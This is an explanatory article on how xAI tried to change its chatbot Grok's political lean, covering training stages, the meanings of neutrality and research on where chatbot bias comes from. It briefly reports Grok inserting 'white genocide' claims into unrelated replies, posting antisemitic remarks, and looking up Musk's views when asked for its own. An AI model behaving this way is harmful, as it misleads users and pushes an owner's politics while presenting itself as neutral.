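# xAI's attempts to change Grok's political stance

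## What Grok is, and the stages at which a chatbot's politics can be set

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. People use it in its own app and on X, the social network Musk bought when it was still called Twitter, where anyone can bring Grok into a public conversation by tagging it. Since Grok launched in November 2023, Musk has complained that its political answers lean left, and xAI has tried to change that. Grok had two public failures in 2025. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and in July it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

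A developer can change a chatbot's politics at four stages. It can choose the text the model first learns from, train the model further on human judgements of its answers, give it standing instructions, or control what it looks up while answering. These methods differ greatly in speed, cost, and how much else they change about the chatbot.

### The company and its names

Musk said he wanted an AI that was "truth seeking" and had a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune (2026). His rocket company, SpaceX, has adopted the first idea in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its sale of shares to the public, which describes Grok as a model built on the pursuit of objective truth. The same passage acknowledges that AI models are "shaped by the values, objectives, and design choices of their creators".

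SpaceX now owns xAI. xAI's purchase of X took effect on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI with shares on 2 February 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion, and in May Musk announced that xAI would stop existing as a separate company. SpaceX went public on 12 June. On 6 July xAI's account on X announced the new name SpaceXAI, which Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* reported.

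That name lasted about three months. On 4 October Musk posted that the unit would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) explained that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump wants people to use instead of "artificial intelligence". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) used the new name by 12 October, although the legal entity behind them is still SpaceXAI LLC. Articles from the autumn of 2026 may therefore use any of three names for the same company. It was called xAI in 2025, when both failures happened.

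Musk has remained in charge throughout. He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, and the company told investors that his shares would let him decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. Most of his voting power comes from a class of shares with ten votes each.

Grok is a family of models. Grok-1 came out in November 2023, and SpaceX counted four major versions between then and Grok 4.3 in April 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported another release in September. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier.

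### Three places where people meet Grok

The most visible is the @grok bot, the account on X that replies in public when a user tags it. Everyone who reads the thread sees the answer, which is why a bad one spreads so fast. The app is a private chat, on the web, on a phone or in a tab inside X. The API, short for application programming interface, serves developers and researchers: their own software sends text to the model and receives the reply, with no consumer app in between. (Grok Bot, a separate download, is something else again. Musk said it would also use other companies' models, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*.)

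The same model can answer the same question differently in each of the three, and this needs no hidden trick. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, each time drawing the next piece from a list of probabilities. Those probabilities depend on two things:

p(reply | text in front of the model; weights)

The weights are the numbers inside the model that the developer adjusts during training. A model can have more than a trillion of them, and they stay the same between conversations until the developer trains it again. The text in front of the model is everything it reads before it answers, and the user's question is often the smallest part. If xAI runs the same weights in all three places, the text still differs from place to place.

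In the app, the text given to Grok opens with xAI's instructions for a chat assistant. On X, it opens with different instructions, followed by the public thread. Developers using the API normally supply their own instructions or leave them out. SpaceXAI keeps a public collection of prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Chinese repost of the versions from May 2025, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!*, shows that the app's instructions were a template that changed with the user's settings. Turning search off removed the line about searching the web and X, and turning memory on added a passage about earlier conversations.

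A researcher who asks Grok about immigration through the API is testing the model's weights under the researcher's own instructions. Someone who tags @grok with the same questions that day may get noticeably different answers, even though neither person has made a mistake.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The training software gives it a passage, compares its prediction for the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument. It also learns the different ways people write about taxes, roughly in proportion to how often each appears in the training text, without anyone teaching it a position.

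The developer can change the collection by dropping some sites, adding others, counting certain sources several times over, or rewriting documents before training. These changes end up in the weights, and they are the slowest and most expensive way to alter a chatbot. As a rough guide to the price, SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity that includes about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3,850 per chip. At that rate, a hypothetical training run on 100,000 chips for two months would use about $770 million worth of capacity. For comparison, SpaceX reported a 2025 operating loss of $6.36 billion for its AI segment, which includes X.

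The political result is also hard to predict, because removing one newspaper from the collection leaves its opinions in the thousands of pages that quote or agree with it.

A cheaper variant is to take a model that has finished its main training run and continue the same kind of training on extra text chosen by the developer. xAI has done this for programming. In a post of 25 May 2026, which PCW Plus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* reproduces, Musk wrote that a new Grok model had finished training and that "a lot of Cursor data" had been added during "supplementary training" (Cursor is a tool for writing code with AI). It is technically possible for a company to do the same with political writing.

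### Fine-tuning with raters

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then shapes how it replies by training it on chosen examples or on ratings of answers. Much of this material comes from raters, whom the company pays to write or judge answers. xAI calls them "AI tutors".

A rater may write a model answer to "Should the rich pay more tax?", and training then makes answers like it more probable. Or the model produces two answers, A and B, and the rater picks the better one. In the standard version of this method a second model learns from many such choices to give every answer a score r, under the assumption that

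P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Fine-tuning can shape a chatbot's politics through the choice of questions, the raters' own opinions, and above all the written guidelines the raters follow. If the guidelines require raters to mark down answers that moralise, thousands of their judgements train that preference into the model's weights, and the model applies it even to questions no rater saw. This makes fine-tuning attractive to a company that wants to change a general tendency without listing every topic. For the same reason, the company cannot know in advance how far the change will spread.

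Fine-tuning takes weeks, while a new round of pretraining takes months. In May 2026, for example, Musk posted that fine-tuning had begun, that reinforcement learning would start within days, and that he expected a public release in two to three weeks. (He was using "fine-tuning" in a narrow sense. In the wider sense it includes reinforcement learning, since both steps change the weights after pretraining.) The developer pays for raters and computing time, and the computing bill can be large when the reinforcement learning runs long. Once the new version is released, the change reaches every product that runs on it.

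### The system prompt

A system prompt is a set of written instructions from the developer that the model processes before the user's message. The developer changes it by editing a text file, and the new wording can take effect within minutes. This costs almost nothing, apart from the small expense of processing the new wording for every reply. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so undoing it restores the old behaviour.

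These instructions can be very short. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that when xAI published its prompts in May 2025, the one for the feature that answers tagged posts on X contained the sentence "You are extremely skeptical". Such a sentence has an effect only because fine-tuning has already taught the model to follow a developer's instructions. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on the model's weights, and the same sentence may change one version of Grok much more than another.

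Outsiders can check some of this against the prompts xAI publishes, but the published files may not be complete or current. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for that month's failure did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand. By September 2026 the last change on GitHub was ten months old and predated Grok 4.3, so the files are weak evidence of the prompts that current versions use.

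### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching posts or web pages and adding them to the model's input while it answers, so that it can use information from after its pretraining cutoff. *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), an unofficial copy of the app's instructions, tells the model that it can search the web and X and analyse individual X users' profiles. SpaceX advertises Grok's access to a stream of some 350 million X posts a day as its advantage over competitors and as a source of "diverse viewpoints".

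At the retrieval stage, the developer decides whether search is on, which sources it covers, how the results are ranked and how many of them the model reads. Changes to these settings take effect from the next question and don't alter the model's weights. Building a good search system takes substantial engineering, and every search uses more computing power, but adjusting an existing system takes little work. Retrieval is unusual in that the developer chooses the sources but other people write the text. If X fills up overnight with angry posts about a court ruling, Grok's answers about that ruling can change by morning, even though xAI has changed nothing.

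A problem at one stage can be fixed at another. In July 2025 xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt, as Willison recorded, and left the search tool in place.

### One reply about taxes

Take an invented case. A user on X posts that a planned state tax on incomes above a million dollars will drive employers away. Two people argue underneath. A fourth person tags @grok and asks whether the claim is true. In simplified order, the model reads:

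1. The system prompt. It is Grok, it is replying on X, it should be brief and sceptical, and it can search.
2. The thread, meaning the original post and the two replies.
3. The retrieved material, say five posts on X about the tax and two news articles.
4. The question, which is four words long.

When the model starts the search itself, the results come after the question, but it still processes all the text before writing the reply. The answer might be that some employers may leave, but that nobody in the thread has given any figures.

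Suppose someone at xAI now adds one sentence to the system prompt: "Do not play down the economic harm of high taxes." The thread, the search results and the question are the same as before. The reply will probably open with the employers who might leave, and any mention of the missing figures may move to the end or disappear. The added sentence also precedes every other question people ask the bot that day, including those about football and dogs. The model will mostly ignore it when it is irrelevant, but a firmer instruction, such as always to mention the harm of taxes, may make the bot bring up taxes even when replying to a photograph of a dog.

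The same sentence would have a different effect elsewhere. In one of the five retrieved posts, it would be one stranger's opinion among several, and would affect only replies for which the search finds that post. In the raters' guidelines, it would have no effect until the next release, but could then change answers on taxes in the app, on X and through the API, and perhaps answers on welfare and public spending too. As one line in the pretraining collection, it would have no noticeable effect.

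A reader cannot tell from a reply alone which stage gave it its slant. A partial test is to ask the same question through the API with no system prompt and with search off. If the slant remains, and xAI adds no instructions of its own to API requests, the slant comes from the weights, and editing the prompt can at most hide it.

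## Musk's complaint that Grok was "woke", and what "politically neutral" could mean

xAI opened Grok to paying subscribers of X in early December 2023, and within two weeks conservatives who had looked forward to it were complaining about its politics. Musk had promised them an alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he called "woke", a word American conservatives use for left-wing views on race, sex and identity. On those subjects Grok turned out to answer much as ChatGPT did.

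### The complaints of December 2023

One user asked Grok whether trans women are real women, and it answered "yes". When an anti-vaccine influencer asked why vaccines cause autism, Grok replied that they do not, and that numerous studies had debunked the idea. Others objected that Grok endorsed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which Musk has dismissed as propaganda. The Washington Post tried the questions itself and got the same responses, Oremus reported in the newspaper's article *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*.

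Jordan Peterson, a psychologist with a large conservative following, wrote that Grok was "near as woke" as ChatGPT, and he blamed the training text. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, Peterson described academic writing as "saturated by the pathologies of the woke mob" and thought it had corrupted today's language models beyond repair. Musk agreed that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense", but said Grok was still a beta version and would get better.

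By then Musk had already promised a correction. On 8 December David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who studies political bias in AI, had posted a chart of Grok's results on the Political Compass, an online quiz of just over 60 statements. Respondents choose one of four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no middle option. The site then places them on two axes, left to right for economics and libertarian to authoritarian for social questions. Grok and ChatGPT both scored as left-wing and libertarian, with Grok somewhat further left.

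Musk answered that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was taking "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", according to Business Insider India's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023).

### How far to trust the chart

Musk also wrote that some of the quiz's questions were "outright ridiculous" and that many lacked nuance. One of his examples was the statement that what is good for the most successful corporations is always, ultimately, good for everyone. His criticism of the wording was fair, because "always" makes the statement hard to accept even for a committed supporter of business, yet disagreeing with it counts towards the left. Enough statements like this would place a careful respondent further left than they are.

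The wording can't account for the whole result, though. *Musk's AI as 'far left' as ChatGPT*, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, listed some of Grok's answers. Grok agreed that land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold, and it endorsed the Marxist principle that people should contribute what they can and receive what they need. It strongly disagreed that "the freer the market, the freer the people". All three statements are sweeping, so neither a tendency to reject sweeping statements nor a tendency to agree with every statement would explain this mix of answers.

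Within minutes of the post, Igor Babuschkin, an xAI executive, contacted Rozado with questions about the method. Rozado reran the quiz at his suggestion, this time asking Grok to explain its answers, and the result moved towards the centre. Nothing suggests that xAI had retrained Grok between the two runs, so the changed request is the more likely cause. A model that explains its reasons adds qualifications, and any it writes before its final choice become part of the text it uses to make that choice. Some of the distance on the chart therefore probably came from the format of the quiz.

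Rozado told Oremus that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests had. Other quizzes still placed it on the left, labelling it an "establishment liberal", a "left-liberal" and a "progressive". Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quoted Rozado as saying that its answers "tend to often be left of center". He later gave eleven tests to 24 language models, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reported that most of them, including Grok, came out left of centre. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) conceded that forcing a model to pick from a fixed list does not reflect how people normally use one.

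### Four meanings of "neutral"

When Musk promised a politically neutral Grok, he did not specify what it would say. xAI said on its website at the time that AI tools should be useful to people of all political views, but nobody can use that standard to judge whether a particular answer is right or wrong. People use "neutral" in at least four ways, and a developer who satisfies one can easily violate another.

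On a chart with a centre, "neutral" can be read as the midpoint of public opinion. For a question with a scale, such as the top rate of income tax, a developer could find the rate that half the public thinks too high and half too low, and train the model to favour it. But the midpoint depends on which public the developer chooses, and it moves from one election to the next. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that researchers attribute the left lean of chatbots partly to training data with a global perspective. A view that is average worldwide may be well to the left in Texas. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) raises the more fundamental objection that moderate views are a political position like any other. For example, a model that always recommends a compromise on abortion sides with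 the people who want one.

A developer can avoid choosing a position by having the model give both sides. Fisher and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism", after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in a free society will always disagree reasonably about how to live. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and equal space can make a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one. Grok 3 showed some of this tendency in February 2025, when Axios tested it for a day and found it sometimes more willing than its rivals to entertain "both sides" where they gave definite answers (*Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road*, 2025). Most climate scientists would say that climate change is an urgent threat to the planet, but Grok did not give a plain yes when asked, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started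 Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*.

Judges and statisticians are neutral in another sense, in that they follow the evidence whichever party it suits. By this standard Grok's answer about vaccines and autism was neutral, although it annoyed only one side. Musk's talk of a "maximum truth-seeking AI" suggests the same standard. xAI treated truth-seeking as compatible with every kind of neutrality, and the system prompt it published in May 2025 told Grok to stick to "your core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". But on vaccines the two conflict if neutrality means presenting both sides. Evidence alone also can't settle many political questions, such as whether land should be for sale.

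Finally, "neutral" can describe the developer's conduct, regardless of the model's answers. A neutral company in this sense builds in no political preference, so it writes no partisan instructions and tells its raters to favour no side. Musk accused OpenAI of failing this test when he said its programmers were "training the AI to lie". But a model can pick up a political lean from its pretraining text without anyone at the company wanting it, and if Musk's explanation of December 2023 was right, that is how Grok got its lean. xAI could then leave the lean alone or correct it by building in a preference. A defender of the correction could fairly say that moving a biased model back to the centre favours nobody, but someone at the company still has to decide where the centre is and when to stop correcting.

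Philosophers knew of this problem long before chatbots. *Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 paper on inconsistent goals in AI ethics, recounts Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once. Fisher and colleagues accept that full neutrality is impossible, but they take from another philosopher, Joseph Raz, the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, so a developer can still get closer to it.

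Critics of xAI suspect that the company considers Grok neutral when it agrees with Musk, though nobody there has defined neutrality that way. They base this on the timing of corrections. For example, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Musk promised in June 2025 to fix an answer about political violence after a user complained. An exchange the following month is a better test of the suspicion, because the question was so open and the answer changed so quickly.

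### The greatest threat to Western civilisation

On 10 July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest current threat to Western civilisation was "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation". The remedies it proposed included better media education and regulation of social media and AI platforms, as Latin Times' *Musk rails against own idiotic AI chatbot model declaring misinformation biggest threat* reported. Grok cited the World Economic Forum, American and European government assessments, and books about Donald Trump's unpredictable leadership. It ranked climate change and AI lower, as more external or long-term dangers. Musk responded, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning," in a post quoted by The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk is already raging at Grok 4*.

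By the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates instead, according to eWeek, which summarised a New York Times investigation.

The midpoint of public opinion can't be used to choose between these answers, because threats don't lie along a scale and there is no midpoint between misinformation and low fertility. A poll could show which threat people name most often, but that wouldn't be a midpoint either, and the people who name it might all belong to one political camp.

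Each answer falls short if neutrality means giving both sides. A reply that gave both sides would have explained why many conservatives worry about birth rates or immigration and why many on the left worry about climate change or authoritarian government. Grok's first reply did a little of this by mentioning other possible threats. But the user had asked for a single threat, and a survey of opinion would have left the question unanswered.

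Evidence can help with parts of the question. Birth rates in most Western countries are below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keeps a population steady without immigration, and researchers can count how many people see a false story. But which of these does more harm to a civilisation depends on what one values in it. The World Economic Forum's ranking doesn't settle this, because it comes from a survey of experts' opinions. The known facts about fertility and misinformation didn't change between the two mornings. If the first answer misread them, the correction should have come with a reason, but Musk only called the answer "idiotic" in his post.

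The change is hardest to reconcile with neutrality in the sense of having no built-in preference. Musk, Grok's owner, disliked an answer and announced a fix, and the answer changed within a day. Chance could have played some part, since Grok may answer the same question differently twice, but it would be quite a coincidence for chance to produce this replacement. Musk had previously named declining birth rates as a great threat to Western civilisation, along with empathy and Democratic state judges. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) also noted that the new answer matched his position.

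The exchange supports the critics' suspicion, with two reservations. First, nobody outside xAI knows whether an employee wrote fertility into Grok's instructions. Grok 4 may have found the new answer itself, because that week it was searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Second, Grok often contradicts Musk. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University quoted by eWeek, observed that answers critical of Musk and his positions appeared every day. Some corrections may have moved Grok toward Musk's views, but its answers as a whole don't consistently agree with him.

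### Whether the complaint was fair

Musk was right that there was a lean, and it was not a quirk of one quiz. Studies that ask people to judge ordinary answers have found it as well. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors showed that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They also found that a small change to the prompt could make many models more neutral in users' eyes, and more trusted. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had Americans rate replies without knowing which model had written them. The standard replies of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. (Grok's did not, and in October 2026 a study that Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot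 d’Elon Musk* (2026) covered found Grok recommending the Republican in 92 per cent of nearly 500 races.)

A political slant also matters more in a chatbot than in most products. Experiments cited by Stray and colleagues found that talking with a language model can change people's political attitudes, in one case without anyone intending to persuade them. Newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax bill may not realize that the chatbot has a slant.

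The case against Musk starts from the vaccine answer. A true statement isn't evidence of bias just because it annoys conservatives. Dave Lee made this argument in a June 2025 Bloomberg column, which TechCentral republished. He wrote that the answers of a model trained on the scientific literature will reflect that climate change is real and urgent and that vaccines work. To keep the model "non-woke", xAI would have to limit its information or slant its answers. Fisher and colleagues add that sources on different political sides may differ in quality, so treating them equally could bring in worse information.

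Lee's argument works for vaccines but is weaker for another item on his list, the measurable benefits of DEI, because the answer depends on the programme and on what one measures. It also does not defend the answers Rozado collected. Whether land should be a commodity and whether bottled water is a sad reflection on society (Grok strongly agreed that it is) are questions of value, so evidence cannot justify a model's left-leaning answers to them.

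Both sides of the dispute were therefore right, but about different answers. Musk's public complaints did not distinguish between these answers, and an instruction to be less "woke" doesn't either. A developer who changes whichever answers annoy conservatives will change the one about vaccines as well as the one about land.

### Definitions from the US government and other developers

Thirteen days after the exchange about civilisation, President Trump signed an executive order that made neutrality a condition for selling language models to the US government. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to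 be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order thus combines following the evidence with having no built-in preference. Because the second principle covers only what developers do "intentionally", a left lean that a model absorbed from the internet, as Musk said Grok had, would apparently not break it, while a deliberate correction might. Vendors can also comply by disclosing their system prompt, specifications or evaluations. GovExec (2025) reported that agencies should avoid forcing vendors to hand over model weights. On a plain reading, a company could put a partisan sentence in its system prompt and satisfy the neutrality principle by letting users see it.

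DEI is the only dogma the order names, and the order's description of it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both, so a truthful summary of their findings could put the order's two principles in conflict. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asked what a ban on such "dogmas" would mean in practice.

OpenAI looks at how a reply treats the subject and the user. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five faults:

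- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative, and had another model grade the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower. Charged liberal questions produced more biased replies than charged conservative ones. Under these rules, both of Grok's answers about civilisation would probably be marked as biased for one-sided coverage, and perhaps for stating an opinion as its own. OpenAI's test excluded web search, so applying it to Grok would leave out the posts on X that many of its answers draw on.

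*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's maker Anthropic, compares a model's replies to pairs of prompts that take opposing sides of the same topic. For example, one prompt asks for the case for Democratic health policy and the other for the case for the Republican alternative. A model does well if it helps equally with both, at similar depth and with evidence of similar strength. Across 1,350 pairs, Grok 4, running with its system prompt, scored 96 per cent for even-handedness, level with Gemini and Claude and above GPT-5 at 89 per cent. Claude graded the replies, though checks with GPT-5 as grader gave broadly similar results.

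A model can score highly on this kind of measure and still lean politically. It could write equally good essays for and against a policy to raise birth rates, and still name low fertility when asked for the greatest threat to civilisation. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

Stray and colleagues let the public decide. Suppose two groups disagree about an issue, and let s₁ and s₂ be their average approval of a reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. First discard every reply that another one beats with one group without doing worse with the other. From those that remain, choose the reply with the smallest gap:

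minimise |s₁ − s₂|

For example, three invented replies about a carbon tax might get approval scores from two groups of 0.80 and 0.35, 0.66 and 0.62, and 0.40 and 0.40. The third has equal scores, but it is discarded because both groups prefer the second. The second is then chosen over the first because the gap between its scores is 0.04 rather than 0.45. Discarding replies that both groups like less than another keeps a model from becoming "neutral" by displeasing everyone equally.

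Stray and colleagues tested replies on 20 disputed American issues with 7,434 participants. Replies that gave a short paragraph to each side did best most often. Approval of these replies differed between the sides by under 5 per cent on average, and people rated them less than 10 per cent lower than replies that took their own side. The study covered only policy questions that turn on values, such as whether to tax carbon. It left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing, so its method was not meant to settle what Grok should say about vaccines and autism.

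## Where Grok's initial left lean came from, and attempts to change it in training

Musk and Peterson blamed the internet for Grok's politics. If they were right, Grok acquired its lean in pretraining, and xAI would have to change the text the model learns from. But fine-tuning could also have produced the lean, either because developers train chatbots to be kind and fair or because of the raters and the guidelines they follow. These explanations imply different fixes, and different politics in a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

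### What each explanation predicts

If the pretraining text caused the lean, a base model should already lean left, because it was trained on more left-leaning arguments than right-leaning ones. Fine-tuning on recipes, code and politeness should leave that lean roughly unchanged. Models from different companies should also lean the same way, since they train on much of the same internet text.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes the lean instead to fine-tuning chatbots to be harmless and honest. In practice, a harmless chatbot avoids insults, prejudice and exclusion, which reflects a concern for harm and fairness, the values that liberals put first. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out. Honesty adds to the lean when a chatbot corrects someone who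 denies climate change. On this view, a base model need not lean at all, but any chatbot trained to be harmless and honest must end up on the left, whoever rates its answers.

"Must" is too strong, because the early Grok gave a left-wing answer on whether land should be a commodity, and harmlessness has little bearing on that question.

If the raters are responsible, the base model again need not lean, but the chatbot's lean should vary with who the raters are and what guidelines the company gives them. Rozado thought the lean might be an unintended effect of such guidelines, or of cultural norms that nobody regarded as political. He also suggested that other companies had fine-tuned their models on ChatGPT's output and so copied its lean, though he would have been surprised if all of them had.

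Tests of base models can therefore count for or against the pretraining explanation, but they can't separate the other two. That would require fine-tuning the same base model twice, with different raters. Rozado also raised a mixed possibility, in which pretraining creates a lean that appears only after politically neutral fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions, because the base model is too incoherent to show it in a quiz.

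### Tests before and after fine-tuning

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots, including Grok, each of eleven political quizzes ten times, for 2,640 runs in all. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, which is left-wing and libertarian. Only one quiz, the Nolan Test, placed most of them in the centre. The study also had a smaller part on base models.

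Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the political centre. Random answers scored there too, so this result does not count against the pretraining explanation. On average, 42 per cent of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, compared with 11 per cent for the chatbots. Rozado's automatic grader agreed with his own reading on 93 per cent of sampled chatbot replies, but on only 56 per cent of sampled base-model replies. He called this part of the study inconclusive.

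A base model can look politically neutral by accident. In an extreme case from *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" all 1,222 times. Those answers would score as exactly centrist on a quiz where "no" is the left-wing answer to half the questions.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, designed a measure with this problem in mind. They put 89 political statements to eleven models, four of them base models that they could compare with their fine-tuned versions. Each statement came in 30 forms, some of which reversed its politics, and most allowed a free answer. This produced 88,110 replies. For each side, the researchers subtracted the share of statements the model disagreed with (D) from the share it agreed with (A), and then compared the sides:

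lean = [(A_right − D_right) − (A_left − D_left)] / 2

A negative score means a left lean, and a model that agrees with everything or rejects everything scores 0. The fine-tuned models generally scored further left than the base models, although the scores often changed with the wording. This supports the two fine-tuning explanations, but not decisively. Incoherent answers also pull a score towards 0, so some of the apparent shift to the left may only mean that the fine-tuned models answered more consistently.

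In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 84 unfinished sentences to complete instead of quiz questions. The base model continued in whatever voice the sentence suggested. It completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people and described Trump's presidency as a disaster for the environment. The fine-tuned version answered the political prompts with neutral descriptions or arguments for both sides. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice questions, which don't allow a balanced answer.

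Forced-choice questions probably explain part of the measured left lean, since Grok's result changed when Rozado let it explain itself. They can't explain all of it, because Faulborn and colleagues mostly used free answers, and people who rate ordinary replies also see a slant. Tam also found that the base model had no single political position to measure. It could write as a progressive or as a conservative, depending on the opening words.

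*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) reports conflicting figures on how much fine-tuning adds to a model's left lean. It scored eight models from −100 (right) to +100 (left) on role-plays of 20 political dilemmas. In one table, a "base" version of Alibaba's model Qwen scored 25.71 and an instruction-tuned version scored 26.10, which would suggest that the lean came almost entirely from pretraining. Another table gives them overall scores of 20.03 and 25.24, a gap of about five points.

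The "base" label is also doubtful. The second table calls that version Qwen A22B, and Qwen's model card says Qwen3-235B-A22B went through both pretraining and post-training (fine-tuning in the broad sense). The "base" model also stayed in character through four stages and then reflected on its own performance, which is unusual for a model that has only learned to continue text. Khetan and Khetan probably compared two fine-tuned versions of Qwen, in which case the result is not evidence of where the lean began.

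### The politics of the training text

Researchers can also look for the lean in the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six public collections and used language models to classify each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
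|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | fine-tuning on examples, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | fine-tuning on preferences, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

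Musk was therefore right that the data leaned left. The sorting of articles could be biased, but when checked against human labels, it missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A count of news sites by their known politics also showed a left lean in three of the pretraining collections.

The researchers then asked the models for their positions on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. They included reversed versions to reduce the effect of a tendency to answer "no". The base version of OLMo 3 already took the same side as the fine-tuned versions on most issues, but more weakly. Across eight policy areas, its positions correlated with those in its pretraining text at 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After fine-tuning on examples, the model's positions correlated with those in the fine-tuning text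 at 0.96.

This is the best evidence for the pretraining explanation, but it isn't proof. It covers only eight policy areas, and nobody changed the pretraining text to test whether the model's political stance would change too. The four pretraining collections are also so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

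The last two rows of the table complicate Musk's account. Fine-tuning text contains less politics than pretraining text, but the politics it does contain is much more one-sided. Most of the political text OLMo 3 was trained on therefore leaned left at both stages. It is unclear how much the fine-tuning stage matters. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), a study of models' views on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between those views and the models' fine-tuning data.

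### Whether "pretrained lean" is the right name

"Pretrained lean" is a common shorthand for a political tilt that a developer did not intend, but no one has shown that Grok's tilt came from pretraining. None of these studies tested Grok before fine-tuning. A base model can also write in many political voices, so it can hardly have a consistent tilt in its answers. The text collections examined contained more left-leaning voices than right-leaning ones, and fine-tuning selects the voice that users hear.

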